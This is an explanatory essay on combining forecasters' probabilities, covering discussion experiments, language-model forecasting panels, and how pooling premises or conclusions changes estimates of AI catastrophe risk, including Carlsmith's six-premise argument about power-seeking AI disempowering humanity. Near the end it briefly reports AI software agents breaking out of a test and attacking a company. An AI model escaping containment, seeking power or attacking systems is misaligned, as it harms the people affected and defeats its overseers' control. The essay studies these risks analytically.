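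Another pair of her examples shows how much a short explanation can change the pooled probability. Anma gives a 70% chance that Peter will come to a party, and Alma gives 90%. In one version, each remembers Peter promising a year ago to come. He always keeps his promises, so they doubt only their memories. If each would have said 50% without a memory, and the memories fail independently, their memories together support 95%. In the other version, both heard him promise a few seconds ago, and both know that he sometimes fails to turn up. They have the same evidence and judge it differently, so Eder puts the compromise between 70% and 90%.

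### What an explanation can reveal

By exchanging reasons, two people can discover that they rely on the same source. If the two forecasters with tips from different journalists each say where their tip came from, they will find that both tips go back to the same official.

*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models this by treating each expert's information as a sum of small independent pieces, some of which other experts also have. The experts speak in turn. An expert who hears only the earlier probabilities learns the totals, while one who also hears the explanations learns the individual pieces and can add only the new ones.

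Suppose the prior is 20% and there are four pieces of evidence, A, B, C and D, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. One expert has A and B and says 50%. Another has B and C and says 50%. A third has A, C and D and says 67%. Multiplicative pooling with the 20% prior gives 97%, because it counts the four pieces of evidence as seven. If the experts share their reasons, the second adds only C and the third only D, which gives the correct 80%. If the third had held A, B and C instead, the experts would have reported the same probabilities as before, but the correct answer would have been 67%.

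The model is theoretical and assumes that an explanation reveals exactly which pieces of evidence an expert holds. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that exchanging beliefs alone can pool everything people know if their signals are independent given the truth, so explanations are valuable because evidence overlaps.

Experts need an incentive to write out their reasons, since explaining takes work and a bare probability influences the listener just as much. Srinivasan and colleagues propose paying each expert according to how much her report improves the forecast of a supervisor, who commits beforehand to ignoring any report without an explanation. Under this commitment, truthfully reporting both beliefs and reasons is an equilibrium for the experts.

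Explaining their credences also shows people whether they disagree about facts or about priors or judgement. The two analysts who swapped positions each wrongly assumed that the other had private evidence. They could have avoided this mistake by saying that they had read only the trial summary. Eder points out that two people who report the same number may also have different evidence or reasoning.

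### What explanations leave unsettled

People who have shared every document may still hold different priors, so they can run out of new facts long before their estimates converge, as forecasters did when they argued about AI risk. Eder's average of those priors is a compromise, and nothing in the exchange shows that the true figure lies near it.

A similar problem arises when people interpret the same facts differently. When analysts disagree about how strong the evidence in a trial summary is, they may find a mistake, such as a misread table, by discussing their reasons. If they find none, the group still has to average their judgements or trust whoever has the best track record.

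People cannot always state their evidence as reasons that others can examine. An experienced dermatologist may recognise a dangerous mole without being able to say what distinguishes it from a harmless one. A group that pooled only stated reasons would discard this knowledge, so it should keep her probability and use her past accuracy to decide how far to adjust its own in response. But it should not also count the reasons she can state as separate evidence, because her probability already reflects them.

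Eder also assumes that all the evidence is true. If some of it is false, sharing can do harm, because one member's false report becomes part of everyone's evidence.

### Debates in groups of five

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest experiment on discussion, in which 5,180 people at a public event estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered eight questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five, and each group had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

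Among the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' initial answers. A second chance to think does not explain this result, because averaging people's second answers reduced the error by less than 3% on the four questions the groups had not discussed.

Navajas and colleagues found that the agreed answers were less biased than the average of the same groups' initial answers. This matters because averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but not errors that everyone makes. If n independent answers share a bias, their average has a mean squared error of

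bias² + variance/n

Averaging across a crowd of 1,400 already removes nearly all the variance, so adding more people would hardly help. Discussion did help, because it reduced the bias, although it also moved the groups further apart.

The table illustrates this trade-off with hypothetical figures. Individuals have a bias of 10 units and a standard deviation of 20, while the answers groups agree on have a bias of 5 and a standard deviation of 15.

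| Groups | People | Squared error, average of initial answers | Squared error, average of agreed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 180 | 250 |
| 2 | 10 | 140 | 138 |
| 3 | 15 | 127 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 120 | 81 |
| 280 | 1,400 | 100 | 26 |

The experiment showed the same pattern. One or two agreed answers were no better than the initial answers of five or ten people, three beat the initial answers of fifteen, and four beat the whole crowd.

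The groups seem to have done more than average their members' answers. Navajas and colleagues applied seven simple rules to the initial answers, including the mean, the median and a confidence-weighted average, and the groups' answers were more accurate than those from any of the rules. They then repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 people and asked how the groups had reached agreement. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" an average of 7.7, while averaging the estimates scored between 3.5 and 5.0, depending on the question. These ratings are self-reports, and both experiments used general-knowledge questions, which are easier to reason about aloud than many forecasts.

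### When talking adds information

Discussion can help most when group members hold different pieces of evidence that point to the right answer only when combined. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In the most extreme cases, each person's own evidence supports a wrong answer, so averaging or voting cannot produce the right one.

Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016), in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments*, argue that talking should add little when everyone has the same evidence, as when people estimate the number of beans in a jar, or when nobody knows much, as when American students estimate the population density of Switzerland. They tested the idea on about 300 Chicago students in teams of three, who answered up to ten questions three times each. In some teams members worked alone, in others they saw their teammates' answers after each round, and in others they also saw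 written reasons. Because groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, the instructions asked students for insights their teammates were unlikely to have.

The teams' answers converged strongly, especially when members gave reasons, but the effect on accuracy was unclear. Answers improved with feedback on six or seven of the ten questions (the draft gives both figures), and the differences between the conditions were statistically significant on only three. Some questions that Hastie and colleagues had not expected to benefit also did.

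One team's estimate of the number of stations on Chicago's elevated railway shows that better reasons may not produce a better number. One student multiplied 25 stops by six lines and got 150. A teammate listed eight lines, two of them short, and the first student then pointed out that several lines share stations downtown. The teammate adjusted for this and estimated about 130. The true figure was 145, so the first, cruder estimate was closer.

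### Language models with different documents

Researchers can control who has which evidence when the forecasters are language models. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, with up to 30 documents on each. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini received the half of the documents that best matched the question, and each also received its own share of the rest. The models gave probabilities with written reasons, read each other's responses, and revised their forecasts once. The pooled forecast was an average of their log-odds that gave more weight to extreme forecasts.

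| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.178 |
| Every model receives all the documents | 0.193 |
| Third round of discussion | 0.196 |
| No discussion | 0.206 |
| Discussion without written reasons | 0.211 |

Some of these gaps may be due to chance. Li and colleagues ran the full system three times, and it averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.193 for models with all the documents. The gap between discussion with and without reasons is larger, so it is more credible.

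Splitting the documents adds no information, so an ideal forecaster who read all 30 would do at least as well as any panel that divided them. Any gain must come from how these models process evidence. Perhaps each model attends better to a shorter list, or the models' mistakes become more varied.

Forecasters who exchange only numbers can gain information about the outcome, because other people's numbers reflect evidence they lack. Li and colleagues also claim that this can never happen, which would be true if each forecaster's revision depended only on her own previous number. The three drug forecasters moved from 50% to 80% by exchanging only probabilities. To do that, they had to know what evidence each number implied, and the models in this experiment probably did not.

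### Does discussion make errors correlated?

Averaging works because people's errors differ, and discussion tends to give people the same errors. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière note that averaging and voting rely on diverse, independent opinions, and that discussion tends to make opinions less diverse and independent, yet has improved individual answers in small groups.

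The harm from discussion depends on how many people talk to each other. Suppose discussion makes the errors of a group's members correlate at 0.8. The formula for the equivalent number of independent experts then gives 1.25 for one group of 100 people and about 24 for twenty separate groups of five, provided that the groups' errors are independent. This calculation overstates the harm because it leaves out whatever people learn from the discussion, but it explains why small groups that don't talk to each other are safer than one large one.

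The crowd experiment supports this advice. After discussion, answers varied less within groups and more between them. Navajas and colleagues compared averages of revised answers from whole groups with averages of the same number of revised answers, each from a different group. Taking one answer per group reduced the error by 26% on average. The average of five such answers was more accurate than the average of all the initial answers in the auditorium.

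Errors correlated by shared evidence also differ from errors correlated by imitation. If the drug forecasters share all their evidence, they will all say 80% and their remaining errors will be identical, but they will still be better off than when they all said 50%. If they had instead copied the first speaker, their errors would be just as correlated and they would have learned nothing.

Groups can guard against imitation by writing down their estimates before anyone speaks, as the people in the crowd experiment did. If members also record the evidence behind their estimates, the group can tell afterwards whether a change of mind followed a new fact or just another person's number. If the discussion goes badly, the group can pool the original estimates instead.

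In the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in a 1963 paper, organisers similarly collect opinions with justifications, share the justifications with the panel, and ask again.

### Pooling before and after discussion

The right way to pool a group's estimates depends on how much the members have already told each other. Suppose the three drug forecasters, who all read the same summary, reveal their private items one at a time. Their shared evidence grows with each item, but the group's total evidence always supports 80%.

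| Private items revealed | Reports | Probability from shared evidence | Plain average | Multiplied, dividing out the shared evidence | Multiplied, still dividing out the original 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 50%, 50% | 33% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| One | 50%, 67%, 67% | 50% | 61% | 80% | 94% |
| Two | 67%, 67%, 80% | 67% | 71% | 80% | 98% |
| All three | 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 99.6% |

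Before discussion, the average is far too cautious and the group needs to multiply. After a full exchange, the average is right, and extremizing it double-counts evidence. Any remaining disagreement comes from the members' priors or judgement, so averaging is the appropriate way to settle it. During the exchange, multiplication works only if the divisor is updated to include the evidence members have shared so far.

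The Good Judgment Project fits this pattern, since the pooled forecasts of its superforecaster teams needed little or no extremizing, unlike those of ordinary participants. But discussion within teams may not be the only reason, because the organisers selected superforecasters for their accuracy.

An organiser with several separate teams may need to average probabilities within each team and multiply odds between teams. Suppose two teams have both read the encouraging summary, which supports 33%. One team talks until its members agree on 67%, and the other until its members agree on 50%. Averaging the two results gives 58%. If the teams found independent evidence beyond the summary, multiplying their odds of 2:1 and 1:1 and dividing once by the summary's odds of 1:2 gives 4:1, or 80%.

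## Pooling the steps or the conclusion of a multi-step AI risk estimate

People often estimate the probability of AI catastrophe through an argument with several steps, and they can disagree about any step. A group that wants a single estimate can pool its members' probabilities for each step and multiply the results, or it can have each member work out a final probability and pool those. The two procedures can give very different answers, even with the same people and the same pooling rule.

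### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides one such argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. The AI systems he considers make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He gives each premise a credence, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

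| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
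| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication doesn't require the premises to be independent. The probability that two things both happen is always the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. In a longer chain, each step's probability is conditional on all the earlier steps.

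Carlsmith published his figure of about 5% in April 2021. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, published twelve people's reviews of the report. The lowest total was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was at least 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who explains his figure in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, whose median total was 1%. All these figures date from 2021 to 2023, and the people who gave them may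 have changed their minds.

### Two steps and two forecasters

Suppose an argument has two steps, and Ann and Ben both think the steps are independent.

| | Ann (step one, step two) | Ben (step one, step two) | Their conclusions | Average of the conclusions | Average of each step, then multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree in opposite directions | 90%, 10% | 10%, 90% | 9% and 9% | 9% | 25% |
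| Ann finds both steps more likely | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 81% and 1% | 41% | 25% |

Averaging each step separately ignores which figures came from the same person, so it gives 50% for both steps in both rows, and 25% for the conclusion. Averaging the forecasters' conclusions takes this into account. The result differs from 25% by the covariance between their answers to the two steps. The covariance is the average, across forecasters, of each person's distance from the mean on step one times their distance from the mean on step two. Ann's answers of 90% and 10% are +0.4 and −0.4 from the mean, which multiply to −0.16. Ben's distances also multiply to −0.16, so the average conclusion is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, or 9%. In the other row both products are +0.16, which gives 41%.

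A group can still pool step by step and get 41%, but it has to change the weights as it goes. Let a₁ and a₂ be Ann's and Ben's probabilities for step one, and b₁ and b₂ their probabilities for step two given step one. A linear pool with equal weights then gives

pooled probability of step two given step one = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

In the pooled probability of step two given step one, each forecaster's weight is proportional to the probability she gave step one. If Ann gives both steps 90% and Ben gives both 10%, the pooled probability of step two is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 82%. Their average for step one is 50%, so the pooled probability of the conclusion is 50% × 82% = 41%. If Ann instead gives step one 90% and step two 10%, and Ben gives the reverse, the pooled probability of step two is 18% and that of the conclusion is 9%.

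This is Raiffa's rule for updating the weights of a linear pool, with step one as the new fact. If step one happens, the group should give Ann more weight on step two, because she expected step one and Ben didn't.

The adjustment is too large if their success on step one is only weak evidence about their judgement on step two. Knowing how to forecast progress in computer chips, for example, may not help someone forecast how governments will react to an accident.

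### What the order does to Carlsmith's reviewers

Nine of the reviewers gave a figure for each of the six premises. The results below pool their figures with Carlsmith's, weighting all ten people equally.

| Pooling rule | Pool each premise, then multiply | Multiply each person's premises, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| Geometric pool | 4.7% | 1.5% |

With arithmetic averaging, pooling the conclusions gives nearly twice the result of pooling the steps, because people who thought one premise likely tended to think the others likely too. The higher figure depends heavily on Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, whose probabilities for the premises multiply to 44% and 30%. Without them, it would be 4.0%.

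Geometric pooling gives a lower figure when applied to the conclusions than when applied to the premises. This is partly because of Thorstad's total of about one in five million. Leaving him out would raise the pooled conclusion from 1.5% to 5.1%. Rescaling also contributes to the gap, because it raises the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities whenever people disagree, and pooling the premises rescales six times instead of once.

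The superforecasters' medians show a similar gap. Their medians for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was about 1%, five times as high. Some of them may have been reluctant to give a figure below 1%.

### The premise-based approach

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, develop a general theory of pooling premises first. A group chooses some events as premises, usually basic ones such as "it will rain" rather than combinations such as "rain or heat". Its probability for each premise may depend only on the members' probabilities for that premise. It then gives every other event a probability consistent with those of the premises.

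The probabilities of the steps usually only partly determine the probability of the conclusion. If two steps each have a pooled probability of 50%, the probability that both happen can be anywhere from 0% to 50%, so 9%, 25% and 41% are all possible. The 25% figure assumes that the steps are independent. For rain and heat, Dietrich and List suggest that the group could also pool its members' views about how the two are correlated.

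Defenders of putting premises first give two main reasons. First, people usually form opinions about combined events from their opinions about basic ones, so their other beliefs may add nothing relevant to how likely a premise is. Second, a group that reasons from premises to conclusions behaves more like a single rational agent.

The approach also avoids what Dietrich and List call a "spurious" consensus. When Ann and Ben disagree in opposite directions about the two steps, both conclude 9%. A rule that always preserves agreement would have to keep the 9%, even though they agree only on the product. For this reason Dietrich and List consider versions of their theory that preserve agreement only about premises, or about which premises imply others.

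They prove that if a group preserves agreement about implications, and its premises are logically connected in certain ways, it must use a weighted average for each premise, with the same weights for every premise. Their climate example has such a connection. It can't all be true that carbon dioxide is above a threshold, that this level melts the summer ice, and that the ice is still there in summer, though any two of these claims are consistent.

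Requiring each member to have the same weight on every step is a problem for panels of specialists. Suppose Ann assigns 90% to each of two steps, Ben assigns 10% to each, and they are both sure that the steps are either both true or both false. If the group gives Ann 80% of the weight on step one and Ben 80% on step two, the pooled probabilities are 74% and 26%. The steps now have different probabilities, although every member thinks they are equivalent. A panel that varies its weights by step may lose this kind of agreement.

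### Juries that vote on the reasons or the verdict

Legal scholars and philosophers have had a similar dispute about yes-or-no votes. Suppose a builder is liable only if a contract was valid and the builder broke it. One juror accepts both premises, another accepts only the first, and a third accepts only the second. A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also thinks the builder isn't liable.

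Condorcet's jury theorem implies that voting on the premises is better if a group wants to reach the right verdict for the right reasons. Voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable if only the verdict has to be right.

Suppose each juror judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, independently, and all four combinations of true and false premises are equally likely. With three jurors, voting on the premises and voting on the verdict are each right about 81% of the time. With eleven, voting on the premises is right 92% of the time and voting on the verdict 86%. When both premises are true, each juror accepts both only 49% of the time, so adding jurors doesn't make a majority for liability more likely in a vote on the verdict. Voting on the verdict does better when the builder isn't liable, because the jurors' mistakes rarely produce a majority for liability.

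Dietrich and List note that the parallel requirements for yes-or-no votes can leave one member deciding everything. A group that reports probabilities can avoid this result by averaging them.

### Where the evidence lies

Averaging the step estimates doesn't recover private evidence, and neither does averaging the conclusions, but seeing the step estimates makes that evidence easier to locate. Suppose an argument has two independent steps, each with a common prior of 50%. An engineer has private evidence that raises step one to 90%, and a political scientist has private evidence that raises step two to 90%. Neither has private evidence about the other step, so each gives the conclusion a probability of 45%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would give it 90% × 90% = 81%.

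| Method | Pooled conclusion |
|---|---|
| Average the conclusions | 45% |
| Average each step, then multiply | 49% |
| Multiply the odds of the conclusions and divide out the 25% prior | 67% |
| Multiply the odds for each step, divide out the 50% prior, then multiply the steps | 81% |

Multiplying the odds of the conclusions gives too low a probability because the two experts' evidence isn't independent given that the argument fails. In that case, if step one happens, step two must fail, so evidence for one step makes evidence for the other less likely. Pooling each step separately avoids this because only one expert has evidence about each step.

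Carlsmith's premises require different kinds of knowledge. His credence in the first premise comes from research on the trajectory of AI progress, while the fourth depends partly on regulation, market pressure and whether people respond to early accidents. A panel that pooled only its members' final probabilities couldn't tell which members had evidence about which step.

The case for pooling conclusions is strongest when the steps depend on each other. Suppose Ann and Ben both give step one a probability of 50%, and both think step two has a 90% chance if step one happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each therefore gives step two an overall probability of 50%, and gives both steps happening a probability of 45%. A group that collected only the overall probability of each step and multiplied them would get 25%. Asking for conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith does, solves this problem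 when everyone imagines the same earlier steps.

Carlsmith warns that his premises are imprecise, so people who disagree about one may have different things in mind. He thinks the probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous. One anonymous reviewer gave the sixth premise a probability far below 0.1%, possibly because of a misunderstanding. If the group combined one person's probability for premise three with another's for premise four, it could end up with a chain of estimates that nobody believes. Pooling conclusions avoids this because each conclusion comes from one person's own estimates.

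People may also disagree about something that affects every step, such as how hard it is to control a system more capable than its makers. If Ann says 90% to both steps because she thinks control is hard, and Ben says 10% to both because he thinks it is easy, each person's two answers reflect a single view about control, not separate pieces of evidence. If one of them is right and nobody knows which, the correct figure is 41%, the average of Ann's 81% and Ben's 1% for the conclusion.

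### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think that long chains make risks look too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI catastrophe, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman quotes his account, and replies to it, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky describes three problems:

1. People multiply probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier steps. Even people who try to condition on them don't realise how much they would have changed their minds if those steps had really happened.
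2. They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so the steps on their list don't all have to happen.
3. They prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can drive the product close to zero.

Yudkowsky gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Trump's win doesn't prove that Silver's estimate was unreasonable, but Yudkowsky suspects that Silver multiplied probabilities based on his original view of Trump's chances, without updating that view for the earlier stages Trump would already have passed.

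Averaging the probabilities at each step before multiplying them can make the total much too low. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two views of a five-step argument, one that gives each step a probability of 90% and another that gives each step 50%. If she uses the average, 70%, at every step, her total is 17%. But the two views imply totals of 59% and 3%, which average 31%. Each step that happens should move her toward the view that made it more likely, so if the first four steps happen, her probability for the fifth should be 87%, not 70%.

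The preference for middling probabilities can matter even more. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, the product is 74%. Someone who never assigns a step more than 80% will get at most 26%.

Kaufman replies that the method is sound when used carefully. Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of whether people frozen after death will ever be revived. Kaufman points out that all his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other plausible route to revival. He accepts that it is hard to imagine fully that surprising steps have already happened. But he notes that businesses often estimate how many people will complete a series of steps by estimating each step, which works much better than guessing the total. Those businesses can count how many people complete each step, but nobody has such data on AI catastrophe.

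Carlsmith accepts that each of the three problems could affect his estimate. He calls it a lower bound because catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false, and says he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for this. He also argues that using few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He had tried to make the versions consistent, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference. He also doubts that the exercise removes much bias.

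Soares gives those three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thinks this is probably too low, partly because he may not have fully corrected for the fallacy and partly because some routes to catastrophe don't fit the premises. Kokotajlo's probabilities for six premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Lifland's multiply to 30%, and he gave 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. A group that pooled only the premise probabilities would lose these corrections.

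Soares also thinks people should ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive. A long list of conditions for either survival or catastrophe can make that outcome look too unlikely. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a related error, listing many alternative routes to an event and slightly overestimating each one. Ten independent routes with a 3% chance each give a total of 26%, but if someone puts each at 10%, the total is 65%.

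One blogger recently multiplied the probabilities of five stages to reach a low probability of AI catastrophe. A critic replied with Yudkowsky's charge, pointing out that even a 90% chance at each of five stages gives only a 59% chance overall.

### Mixing different people's premises

In 2022 an entrant in an essay contest on AI risk pooled premises from a larger group. He surveyed 42 readers of online AI risk forums, using questions based on Carlsmith's. He then built 5,000 chains by picking one person's answer at random for each premise and multiplying the results. The geometric pool of these chains was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% before he allowed for the spread in the survey answers. About half the chains were below 3%, and he concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

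He acknowledges that the method breaks down when the steps are correlated. Taking each premise's probability from a different person removes any tendency for people who find one step likely to find the others likely too, so the arithmetic average of the chains equals the product of the average probabilities for each premise. For the ten people who assessed Carlsmith's premises, mixing their estimates this way would cut the average from 10.6% to 5.6%.

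But mixing hardly affects a geometric pool of small probabilities. The logarithm of a chain's total is a sum with one term for each premise, so combining premises from different people leaves its average unchanged. The ten people's geometric pool would stay at about 1.5%. The low figure in the contest essay therefore came mainly from using a geometric pool for the totals.

The spread of the chains measures how much people disagree, not how common low-risk worlds are. Suppose two equally credible people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and 30%, and exactly one of them is right. There is an even chance that the risk is only 0.1%, but the overall probability of catastrophe is 15%. The geometric pool of 2% is a compromise between their judgements and doesn't show that the world is probably safe.

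## What an averaged probability of AI catastrophe contains

Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe come from asking many people one question about the outcome and reporting the mean or median answer, not from multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. The result depends on how researchers word the question, whom they ask and which average they choose, and readers can learn little from it about the evidence behind the answers.

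### The current figures

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its newest results in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the details. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. A year earlier, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

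The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent expert figures, from a survey of the institute's expert panel in May and June 2026. The survey asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, with separate answers assuming slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

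The institute's researchers had asked similar questions in 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the tournament's medians for AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

| Respondents | Event | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 18.3% | 10% |
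| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 16.2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Not given | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | The same | Not given | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | Not given | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | Not given | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Not given | 3% |
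| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | Not given | 0.38% |

Two of the medians in the table are 10%, but they are for different outcomes. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive, and an AI that took permanent control might kill far fewer than a tenth. The panel's 10% is also conditional on rapid progress, so anyone who wants an unconditional figure must also estimate how likely that is.

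The threshold for a catastrophe makes an even bigger difference. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. They counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic. The institute's panel, which considered the deaths of a tenth of humanity, gave median probabilities for 2030 of 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

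Small changes in wording can matter too. The AI Impacts respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

The answers also depend on who replies. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers and gave a mean of 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to differences in wording, answer format and date.

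Press reports often fail to distinguish the mean from the median. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines turned the 2023 median into the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls the 5% a mean, but the mean was more than three times as high.

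### Ten answers and four results

Suppose ten people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. These answers are invented, but they resemble the survey's in having a mean far above the median. About half are 10% or more, as in the 2024 survey. The pooling rules give:

| Pooling rule | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | 19.3% |
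| Median | 7.5% |
| Geometric pool | 7.7% |
| Geometric pool, extremized from 50% by a factor of 1.73 | 1.3% |

The highest figure is about fifteen times the lowest. The arithmetic average and the geometric pool differ much more here than on the tournament questions described earlier, because these answers range from one in a thousand to nine in ten.

The two highest estimates account for 14 of the 19.3 percentage points in the arithmetic average. Without the 90% estimate, the average would fall to 11.5%. The geometric pool is more sensitive to very low estimates. If the person who said 0.1% had said one in a million, the geometric pool would fall from 7.7% to 4.0%, while the arithmetic average would still be 19.3%.

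*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the real answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 100%. A geometric pool breaks down when anyone claims certainty, so nobody could calculate one from the full set without first altering some answers. The median works with every answer unaltered, which is a practical reason to report it, but it ignores how far the other answers lie from the middle. If the three highest of the ten answers had all been 11%, the median would still be 7.5%.

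### What the respondents share

People who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe have mostly read the same published arguments, seen the same test results and used the same AI products. They also learn about the same incidents, such as the one in July 2026 when OpenAI's software agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Each piece of shared evidence affects many estimates, but a pooled probability should count it only once.

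Forecasters also share one another's numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Within days the BBC asked the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton about a 10% chance. According to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he called it "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. A list of experts who say 10% could include both men, but Hinton was agreeing that a figure offered to him was reasonable, which is weaker evidence than an estimate he reached on his own.

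Language models are an extreme case of shared evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and the typical answer was about 10%. The researchers caution that the answers aren't independent and probably echo published polls. If so, adding the models' answers to a pool of human opinions would count the polls again.

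### What they don't share

Staff at AI companies probably have the most important private evidence, because they see unreleased models and unpublished safety tests. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few of these people, because the leading companies publish less and less in the conferences and journals it drew names from.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article, describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at the first two, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The organisers admit that they recruited through their own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. Colleagues may also have seen the same internal results, so the twelve interviewees might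 have only three separate bodies of unpublished evidence, one from each company.

Insiders may not report their real credences either. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. No pooling rule can correct for this unless somebody knows how much the reported credences differ from the real ones.

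Other private evidence comes from specialist knowledge. A virologist may know which steps in making a pathogen are hard to learn from documents, and a former regulator may know how quickly governments act after an accident. Each might rely on published arguments for the rest of the question.

### How many independent opinions

A large survey measures opinion precisely. AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of its question from 1,489 people and got a mean of 18.2%. Even if those answers were as spread out as possible, the standard error would be only one percentage point. The standard error measures how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion of people like the respondents, not how close that average is to the right probability.

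By the earlier formula for the equivalent number of independent experts, 1,489 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide as much evidence as about ten independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much as two. Nobody can measure this correlation for AI catastrophe because there are no outcomes to compare the answers with. The respondents' shared reading suggests the correlation is far from zero, so the survey probably contains the equivalent of a few independent opinions rather than hundreds.

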